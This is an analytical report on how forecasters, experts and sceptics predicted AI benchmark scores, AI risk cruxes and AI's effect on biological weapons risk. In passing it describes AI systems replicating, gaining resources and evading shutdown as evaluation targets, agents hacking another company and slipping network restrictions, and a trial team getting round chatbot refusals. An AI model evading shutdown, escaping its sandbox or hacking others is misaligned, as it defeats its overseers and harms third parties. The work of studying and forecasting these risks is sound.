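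On the four tests scored in percentages, the average error was about minus 7 points, nearly all of it from Cybench and OSWorld. The forecasters got FrontierMath almost exactly right and overestimated SWE-bench Verified, so they were not simply predicting high scores for everything. The RE-Bench result is less certain because it is based on one model and five of the seven tasks, and a newer model might have scored higher.

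Some of those who underestimated Cybench scores thought that a company with a high hacking score would avoid publishing it because the result would attract scrutiny. Their forecast was as much about incentives as about ability, and it overestimated companies' reluctance to publish. Others seem to have judged the test hard without looking at how quickly scores were already rising.

The survey's respondents were recruited from the readers of an AI newsletter, so they are not a sample of experts, and they forecast only one year ahead, compared with two or three in the tournament. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this later. Taking the recent rate of improvement seriously seems to have helped, and a person can do that while thinking that benchmarks have little to do with replacing human workers.

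### Are the tests at fault?

One objection is that the scores exaggerate what AI can do. A model may have seen the questions in training (contamination). Developers can also tune a model to one famous test, and the test can contain mistakes. If so, the experts might have judged AI's real progress correctly and been wrong only about the test scores.

But the forecasters had agreed to predict scores. If companies have strong reasons to raise a score, a good forecaster should expect them to do so, and several of AI Digest's respondents cited this as a reason for high forecasts on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasts were therefore still wrong even if contamination and tuning raised the scores, but these factors weaken the inference that experts also underestimated the systems' ability.

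SWE-bench Verified illustrates how much weaker that step becomes. The benchmark has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model's repair counts as correct if it passes the program's own automatic tests. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability usefully. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would make their scores too high. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions, which would make scores too low.

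Those faulty problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would have scored about 84 per cent, not far above the 80.9 per cent that the best model had reached by the end of 2025. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that flawed questions were holding scores down, because it put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent and at least one model had solved 87 per cent of the problems when each problem was counted separately. That 87 per cent is compatible with 16 per cent of problems being faulty, because a faulty test may reject one correct solution and accept another, and a model that has memorised the original fix can pass where one that works out its own correct solution fails.

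The audit thus casts doubt on the one benchmark in AI Digest's survey on which forecasters had been too optimistic. Their forecasts may have been too high only because the test rejected correct solutions. Without SWE-bench Verified, forecasts of the percentage scores were too low by an average of about 11 points, rather than about 7. The audit is a good reason to distrust small differences between high scores, but it doesn't overturn the finding that forecasts were too low on average, because hardly any of the evidence for that came from this benchmark.

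Contamination is also a poor explanation for the tournament's biggest surprise, because the Olympiad sets new problems each year and no model could have trained on the 2025 questions. LiveCodeBench Pro likewise keeps changing its problems. MATH and MMLU are more vulnerable because their questions had been public for years and had spread across the internet. The Olympiad is therefore better evidence than those two of whether experts underestimated real ability, even though it has the problem with early resolution. None of these tests measures how useful a system is in ordinary work, so a forecaster could greatly underestimate the scores on all of them and still judge that usefulness correctly.

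### Moving dates

No one can yet tell whether experts' dates for human-level AI are too early or too late, but the dates have moved closer. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers gave an even chance that machines working without help would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. In 2022 the date was almost unchanged, at 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

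One large revision doesn't show that the earlier forecast was careless, and the survey reached different people each time, only 738 of them in 2022. It is more suspicious that the forecast barely changed in the six years before 2022, because language models improved enormously in that time, but the researchers surveyed may have expected that improvement.

The answers also depend so much on wording that a shift of 13 years is hard to interpret. AI Impacts asked other respondents a question that sounds nearly the same, when machines could carry out every human occupation. In 2023 the date for this was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. It had moved from around the 2130s in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then became 48 years earlier in 2023. Someone who read only this question in 2022 would have concluded that researchers were becoming more sceptical.

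On Metaculus, the typical forecast date for the first general AI system fell from around the middle of the century, before 2022, to the early 2030s by 2023. It then stopped falling, and during 2025 it moved about two years later, even as AI systems were winning Olympiad gold and beating the forecasts on most of AI Digest's benchmarks. These trends may be consistent, because the Metaculus question requires one system to pass several very different tests, including one in robotics, and faster progress in mathematics might not speed up progress on the slowest one. Forecasters can also move their dates later simply because time has passed without a breakthrough. Still, because the forecasts have moved in both directions, it is hard to describe them as experts slowly admitting that AI is progressing faster than they had been willing to accept.

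The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel gives a later date than AI Impacts' 2023 respondents did, but its demanding definition of artificial general intelligence rules out a fair comparison with the older surveys. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work. In 2026, the median expert put an 80 per cent chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Together, those answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The median superforecaster gave the same 80 per cent chance and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

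Asking the same people the same question twice is a better test of drift, and the institute has done this once. In the summer of 2025 and again the following spring, its panel rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved. Most people changed their ratings little, though 15 per cent raised them by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered them by more than one. This is only mild evidence that the first estimates were too low, because it is a single revision over nine months and the question was about AI's effect on society, not the speed of its progress.

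### Who leaned low, and why

The superforecasters of 2022 underestimated AI progress the most, giving the results that came about an average probability of about 10 per cent. AI specialists in the same tournament did so less, giving them about 25 per cent. The broader expert panel of 2025 was at least 19 points too low on hard programming problems, and by 2026 AI had already passed its 2030 forecast for FrontierMath. Enthusiasts with short timelines came close on most benchmarks but were far too low on hacking. On the questions where the institute published all three medians, members of the public usually expected the slowest progress.

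Least-drama bias does not explain this order well. Brysse and colleagues attributed climate scientists' caution to the habits of science and the fear of ridicule from colleagues. If the same habits had produced the low AI forecasts, working AI researchers should have underestimated progress more than superforecasters, many of whom have no scientific reputation to protect in AI. Instead, the researchers underestimated it less. The superforecasters probably got used to expecting little change when forecasting geopolitics and did the same for AI, where it made their forecasts worse.

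The superforecasters also seem to have learned from their underestimates. By 2026 they were ahead of the experts on eight-hour tasks and on AI's skill at forecasting, and they had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had. Because their habit of underestimating progress weakened after a few bad results, it looks more like an ordinary error of judgment than a lasting reluctance to say something alarming.

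Benchmark forecasts are a weak test of whether experts are reluctant to make dramatic predictions. An AI researcher can predict a high score on the MATH benchmark without colleagues thinking her unscientific, but may still hesitate to put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent. There is good evidence that several groups underestimated AI test scores, but they seem to have done so mostly because of how they extended the trend.

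## Have people worried about AI risk predicted better than sceptics?

Superforecasters gave extinction from AI a very low probability and were also the group most surprised by AI test scores in 2025. Their surprise is a reason to trust concerned people more about catastrophe only if people who fear AI also make short-term predictions that differ from the sceptics' and can be checked against events. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people and asked them to find such predictions.

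### The search for questions that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which AI risk sceptics and people concerned about the risk argued online for eight weeks. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and all eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the previous year's tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, recruited partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The two sides also held regular video calls in which one person from each side had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

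The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to new government and public attention to AI rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

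Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Most would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions to be forecast in about ten minutes each and four to be forecast in an hour each. For every question, people estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. A good crux needed both a large effect on the estimate of catastrophe and a real chance of going either way. An AI disaster that killed thousands would alarm the sceptics, but they thought it so unlikely that they expected to learn little from waiting to see whether one happened.

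Rosenberg and colleagues found that the question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade being switched off. In a representative pair of one concerned forecaster and one sceptic, estimates of the probability of catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned member would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If they did not, it would shrink to about 19, mainly because the concerned member would become less worried. Allowing for how likely the pair thought each answer, the expected gap shrank by about 1.2 points, or 5 per cent.

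Other questions would affect the two sides differently. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their own estimates of catastrophe, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic's would not change. For each side, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves had changed their minds.

### What each side expected by 2030

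| Event by 2030 | Median sceptic | Median concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | 70% | 65% |
| AI supplies the key steps in solving a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 5% | 12% |
| The United States requires testing of AI before release | 10% | 80% |
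| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% |

Sceptics and people worried about AI risk had similar expectations of what AI would be able to do, though the sceptics expected slightly more of it in programming and mathematics. The two groups differed widely on whether AI systems would behave dangerously and whether governments would step in.

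Most of these questions won't have an official answer until 2030, but some provisional judgments are possible. By the summer of 2026, AI forecasters roughly matched professional ones, which favours the concerned participants. Investment has grown enormously since 2021, so the sceptics were closer on that. In October 2026 the United States still had no general law requiring tests before release, so the concerned participants' estimate of 80 per cent looks much too high. They erred by being too hopeful, since they expected a protection that hasn't arrived.

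The answer to the question about disabling an AI system may already be yes. Rosenberg and colleagues count autonomous hacking as power-seeking for this question. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and in September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got through its network restrictions. Judges would have to decide whether stopping a run amounts to disabling a system. If they decided that it does, the concerned would have given the event six times the probability that the sceptics gave it. But the median sceptic said the event would raise the chance of catastrophe to only 0.2 per cent.

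Scoring the forecasts before 2030 will also tend to make the concerned look more accurate than they are, because only the alarming outcomes can be confirmed early, and the concerned usually gave those outcomes higher probabilities.

Estimates of the risk if a particular event happens are unreliable. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the second far larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37 per cent. When the same group spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17 per cent, lower than their estimate if no such disasters happened. Perhaps some decided that the disasters would frighten governments into acting.

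### A disagreement about what follows

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, the sceptics with 90 per cent confidence and the concerned with 88. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The concerned group estimated a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the sceptics estimated 30 per cent. The concerned group placed most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period.

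Sceptics argued that an AI's intelligence would not quickly give it control of the physical world, that society would respond to early signs of danger, and that killing every human is very hard. People worried about AI risk started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones after arriving, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics did.

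Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out that group's leading argument, that survival would require many things to go right. The omission matters because the sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Someone who thinks ten safeguards must all hold, each with a 90 per cent chance given that the others have held, puts survival at 35 per cent. Someone who thinks ten failures must all occur, each with an even chance on the same terms, puts extinction at 0.1 per cent. Both multiply correctly, but the first person assumes that extinction is the default outcome and the second assumes that survival is.

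Another commenter thought people worried about AI risk relied on theory because they were predicting a break with the past, for which no precedent could exist. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if this one fails to persuade forecasters with good records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. That has some force, but those forecasters had earned their records on questions where precedent was a good guide. A peer-reviewed journal published the project as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

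### Grading *AI 2027*

The most detailed public forecast from people worried about AI risk is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone. It contains many numbers, so its accuracy is easier to check than that of most warnings.

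The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, early in 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 the group was revising that figure towards 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a step that takes two years in the scenario would take just over three, and at 75 per cent it would take two years and eight months. The scenario therefore overstated the speed of progress, which the superforecasters and the expert panel had understated.

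The AI 2027 scenario's best-known benchmark forecast, that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, was close. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compares this with the 82 per cent that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached at the end of September. The gap of about 3 points means little because the benchmark has faulty tests.

The scenario did much worse on uplift to AI research, meaning how much AI speeds up the people who build it. It appeared before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. AI Futures Project now thinks its starting estimate was too high, and that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had estimated for the beginning of the year. The group at Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, commented that this revision was the main reason the scenario scored only 17 per cent on uplift.

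The score is hard to interpret because it depends on the starting point used. Suppose the forecasters believed that AI was already speeding up the work by 10 per cent and predicted that this would rise to 30 per cent a year later. They then learn that the true figure was zero at the start and 10 per cent after a year. Measured from their original estimate of 10 per cent, AI made no progress. Measured from the corrected figure of zero, it made half the predicted gain. The first method counts the forecasters' error about the starting level as well as their error about the rate of change, while the second counts only the error about the rate.

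Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. The scenario's score of 80 per cent on company finances suggests that every financial measure came in below the forecast, but according to the same comment, the score combined valuation with revenue, which had run ahead of the forecast.

AI Futures Project graded its own work and chose the measures, so outsiders should check the 65 per cent, although a group trying to flatter itself would probably have reported a higher figure. The group treated 2027 as the most likely single year for the decisive breakthrough, but its median dates were somewhat later, so the scenario was never its middle estimate. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that those dates have since moved slightly closer.

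The error was modest compared with those in other forecasts. If progress ran at 65 per cent of the predicted speed, the prediction was about one and a half times the true speed. AI passed the expert panel's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath within about a year. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 65 per cent figure summarises many questions, while FrontierMath is a single question on which the panel did badly. But it suggests that fear of AI did not make these forecasters much less accurate than caution made others.

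### Other forecasts on the record

A fair comparison of named people applies the same rules to both sides. A forecast counts only if the forecaster stated what would happen and by when, in wording fixed beforehand. Forecasters get no credit for simply having had the right level of worry.

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who were both worried about AI risk, estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who was far more pessimistic about AI in general, said at least 16 per cent, and Christiano said about 8. AI did reach the gold-medal standard in 2025, which both had thought unlikely, Christiano more so. His estimate was close to that of the forecasting tournament's domain experts.

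Elon Musk, who has put the risk from AI as high as 20 per cent, overestimated how quickly AI would progress. In April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models, offered to bet a million dollars against it. Marcus was right, because at the end of 2025 no system was better than people in all areas. Musk was also building and selling AI, so his forecast may reflect salesmanship as much as fear.

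Two months after Musk's prediction, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its major predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The three on track could still fail, so the only settled prediction is the wrong one. Aschenbrenner had expected freely downloadable models to fall far behind those of closed companies, and they did not. That error also led him to underestimate a danger, because a model cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded it.

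Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has made some of the clearest claims among the sceptics. He has dismissed the idea that AI will take over the world. He said in a January 2022 interview that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions like this correctly, so his forecast of their capabilities was much too low. One can defend him by saying that a right answer is not real understanding of physics, but then no answer from a model could ever have proved him wrong.

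In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within five years nobody sensible would build AI systems around the existing kind of language model. Such models still dominated the field in late 2026, but the five years don't end until January 2030.

Marcus's most famous claim is the title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If he meant that test scores would stop improving, he was badly wrong. But much of the essay was about trustworthiness, and on that he has a better case, because models still invent facts. He gave neither a measure nor a date, so his critics and supporters can both claim to be right. Two months later he made a more exact prediction, offering to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would not pass three of five tests by the end of 2029. One test was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration gave a nearly identical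 event a 70 per cent chance.

People called sceptics can therefore doubt different things. Marcus doubts what language models can do, but he signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful ones. The superforecasters largely accepted that AI would become very capable but doubted that it would kill everyone. A high benchmark score can be evidence against Marcus's view without being evidence against theirs.

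Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform the economy over decades, a claim that can't be tested for many years. But they also predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The near-tie between professionals and AI in the summer of 2026, on a broader set of questions, is consistent with this prediction, but AI had caught up so quickly that the prediction looks at risk of being proved wrong. People could still dispute whether it had failed, because "meaningfully" is imprecise and the prediction has no deadline.

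People worried about AI risk underestimated AI's progress on the Olympiad, but *AI 2027* and Musk both predicted faster progress than occurred. The sceptics' clearest error was to underestimate AI's capabilities, though Marcus was right about 2025. Several of the sceptics' broader claims cannot be judged yet, or ever. This record slightly favours the worried on capabilities, but a few forecasts remembered because they were striking are a poor sample of what either side has said.

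### Why accuracy did not track fear

Everyone in the 2022 tournament answered the same questions, which should make it a better test. Participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved by 2025 was almost unrelated to how high they rated long-term risk.

The tournament could easily have missed a link between skill at forecasting AI and belief in AI risk, partly because few of its questions concerned AI. If four of the 38 questions produced about a tenth of the variation in people's scores, and skill on the others was unrelated to views on AI, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.1 in the overall scores. With 169 participants, chance alone would move a correlation by about 0.08, which is almost as much.

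The groups also had similar expectations of the near future. The organisers found that superforecasters and experts barely differed on where three AI benchmarks would stand in 2030, a finding Astral Codex Ten quoted in 2023. They did differ on other questions, such as when AI would pass a demanding Turing test. The median superforecaster expected this in 2060 and the median expert in 2045. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, also pointed out that the superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and that a leak had already put GPT-4's at $63 million.

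Most importantly, superforecasters thought that even very capable AI was unlikely to cause extinction. When asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the median superforecaster raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.38 to only 1 per cent. Someone with that view could have forecast every benchmark perfectly and still been among the least worried. Four months of discussion did not change this (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025), because the two sides were not really arguing about benchmarks.

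The lack of correlation between forecasting accuracy and concern about AI is evidence against the claims that only poor forecasters fear AI and that only poor forecasters are calm about it. It does not show that the two sides understand AI equally well.

### What 2030 could settle

Some questions from the collaboration will sharply separate the two sides' forecasting records. For example, the concerned group gave eight times the sceptics' probability to the United States requiring testing before release by 2030, while the sceptics gave four and a half times the concerned group's probability to this not happening. But neither side's median participant would change their estimate of catastrophe either way, so the result would mainly show which side better understood American politics.

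The question about replication and shutdown is closer to the real dispute. A finding that AI had all three abilities would favour the concerned by 25 to 1, but the absence of such a finding would favour the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1, because the concerned also thought it more likely than not that evaluators would find nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's self-copying tests in 2025 addressed part of this question, with mixed results.

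Even the alarming answer would not resolve most of the disagreement. The median sceptic said they would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent, while the median concerned participant's estimate would remain at about 25 per cent.

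## Why did expert verdicts on AI and biological weapons change between 2023 and 2025?

Published verdicts on whether AI helps people make biological weapons reversed twice in about two years, whereas the two sides of the 2023 collaboration barely moved in eight weeks of argument. In June 2023 researchers at MIT warned that chatbots would put pandemic viruses within reach of untrained people. During 2024 two controlled trials and a review of the evidence found little evidence for that fear. By July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had both put special safeguards on new models because they could not rule out the danger. AI improved a great deal in that time, but researchers also built better tests, and the people giving the verdicts changed what they required as proof.

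### The warnings of 2023

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a class exercise in which three groups of three or four people with no scientific training had one hour to ask chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named viruses that experts also consider threatening, and pointed to published methods and possible suppliers. From this exercise, they concluded that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

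The paper's five co-authors doubted that any of the viruses the chatbots had suggested was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and they wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing one. They also called the exercise qualitative rather than rigorous. It had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure how much more the chatbots helped. They published because they found the results worrying enough to act on, which is a low standard of proof but a reasonable one for a first warning. One co-author, Kevin Esvelt, also belonged to a foundation that promotes the kind of DNA screening the paper recommended.

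In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to the Senate that within two or three years AI might supply the knowledge that would-be attackers still lacked, enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He was extrapolating from a trend and did not claim that existing models could do this.

### Two trials with a comparison group

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), of the American research institute RAND, supplied the missing comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They listed Amodei's testimony among the concerns they wanted to examine. Fifteen teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to plan an imaginary biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

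In the main comparison, the four teams without AI averaged 3.52 and the eight teams with it averaged 3.30. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time, so the result was far from statistically significant.

The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the true effect of AI could have been anything from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Even a 0.8-point improvement would have raised the average plan only to about 4.3, and a score of 4 means a plan has multiple flaws. The trial could not rule out a small benefit from AI, but it was fairly good evidence that these models did not turn a typical team's poor plan into a workable one.

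One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the trial partly measured the chatbots' safeguards. When Mouton and colleagues saw this, they added a team skilled at getting round refusals, and it wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24. But that team seems to have succeeded mainly by reading academic papers carefully, and its plan skipped a final round of marking that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Two teams that had access to AI and operational experience, but little knowledge of biology or AI, came last and third from last. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the choice of team members mattered more than access to AI. They also warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being dangerous.

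OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published in the same month, reports a larger trial. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

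### A dispute about a footnote

OpenAI's trial found no statistically significant effect, but that result depended on a statistical correction. OpenAI compared people on five measures in five tasks, separately for biologists and students, which makes fifty comparisons. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, two or three of them would look significant by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, in this case to 0.1 per cent. With only 25 people in each group, a real but moderate effect would usually miss that threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that.

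Marcus, who is known for doubting what AI systems can do, accused the developer of understating what GPT-4 could do. He argued that the correction was a mistake that hid a danger, because the trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and therefore needed only one test. He also pointed out that failing to find an effect can never prove that there is none.

Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the score OpenAI treated as worrying, against one of the 25 without it. Marcus suggested that GPT-4 had made success four times as likely, but if five successes fell at random among the fifty people, at least four would land in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time. The biologists with GPT-4 also did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five tossed coins all landing the same way. But the same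 people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent, and a slightly stronger group of biologists could have produced the whole pattern. Marcus himself proposed a larger trial with a single test chosen in advance.

GPT-4 probably did help the biologists a little on written tasks. OpenAI's staff also wrote that access might increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats. Much of the reassurance came from how people summarised the results. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that RAND had gone too far in concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack, because its trial had tested only planning. He made a similar complaint about OpenAI's summary, since finding information is a long way from making a weapon. He also noted that OpenAI gave participants no credit for later steps once they had missed an early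 one, so someone with one gap in their knowledge could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing.

OpenAI's trial fits the least-drama argument better than most of the AI record does. Its result was suggestive, but OpenAI reached an undramatic verdict by applying a stricter version of the 95 per cent convention that Brysse and colleagues had criticised. OpenAI's staff wrote that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm, and that the usual statistics guard mainly against false alarms, yet they still used those statistics for their main finding. The convention made no such difference to RAND's verdict, because the teams with AI had done slightly worse than those without.

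### The demand for extraordinary evidence

By the end of 2024, a review of the published studies, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), had concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. It quoted an American government commission on biotechnology, which had found in January 2024 that language models offered nothing that was not already on the internet. Its conclusion opened with Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

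Under that standard, people who warn of a danger have to prove it, and Peppin and colleagues wanted proof covering every step of an attack. An attacker must form an intention, choose a pathogen, produce it, and release it successfully. Chatbots had mostly been shown to help with information, which matters in the early steps. The later steps require equipment, materials and practical skill, and Peppin and colleagues found no study linking better information to success in those steps. They also judged specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules too unreliable, and too hard for amateurs to use, to pose much danger yet.

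This is a strong argument that the absolute risk was low, but a weaker one that AI left it unchanged. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of making a sound plan and, given a sound plan, a 1 per cent chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 0.1 per cent. If AI doubles the chance of a sound plan, and the people it helps are as capable in the laboratory as those who could plan without it, the overall chance doubles to 0.2 per cent. If AI helps only people who would certainly fail in the laboratory, the overall chance does not change. Nobody had measured which case was closer to the truth.

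The review had little evidence on either side. Only three of the four studies in its main table compared AI with the internet, and the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without fully explaining its methods. Peppin and colleagues criticised the small samples but still treated the lack of significant results as a sign that AI did not meaningfully increase the risk.

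Several of the reviewers worked for Cohere or Mistral, which build language models, and the review recommended focusing on specialised biological models instead of all general-purpose ones. That advice suited the two companies, although most of the other reviewers came from universities or an independent institute. The reviewers offered no conclusion about future models, and wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk.

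### The virology test and the new safeguards

In April 2025 the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation to which two of the MIT paper's co-authors belonged, published the Virology Capabilities Test. It tests the ability to solve practical problems in complicated virology experiments. Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the same questions.

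This removed one common reason not to worry, the belief that AI had textbook knowledge but lacked the practical knowledge that scientists gain in the lab. The test did not measure uplift, because o3 answered the questions by itself, whereas a novice using it would have to know what to ask.

The companies' language changed in the same months. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. That May, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that someone could try to make something like Covid or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

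That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its safety levels, which requires stronger protection against misuse and theft. As *AI and biological risk* explains, Anthropic ties each level to a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for the third level. It applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had done for every earlier model. In July OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, meaning it might meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence and was acting as a precaution.

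| Date | Evidence | Standard of proof | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, MIT | One-hour class exercise | A plausible demonstration | Chatbots will widen access to pandemic viruses |
| January 2024, RAND | Attack plans by 15 teams | Significant gain over the internet | No gain found |
| January 2024, OpenAI | Answers from 100 people | The same, corrected for many comparisons | "At most a mild uplift" |
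| December 2024, review | Published studies | Proof covering the whole route to an attack | No immediate risk from current models |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Its own tests of Claude Opus 4 | Tests must rule the danger out | Stricter safeguards |
| July 2025, OpenAI | Its own tests of ChatGPT agent | Tests must rule the danger out | Treated as "High" |

### What biologists had expected

Also in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the largest study so far of what experts thought about AI and epidemics. Most of its 46 experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Twenty-two leading generalist forecasters also answered. The median expert thought certain AI abilities would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. One of those abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists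 on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The median respondent thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it already had. The experts had clearly underestimated AI's capabilities, with a median forecast at least five years too late on a test in their own field. Other experts made the same kind of error about mathematics and programming, and knowing biology evidently did not prevent it.

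o3's result may justify a smaller increase in estimated risk than the fivefold one the experts gave in advance, from a median of 0.3 per cent to 1.5 per cent. An expert who tried to picture AI matching the best virologists probably pictured a system from the 2030s, which would also be much better at everything else an attacker needs. o3 reached the score without necessarily having those other abilities.

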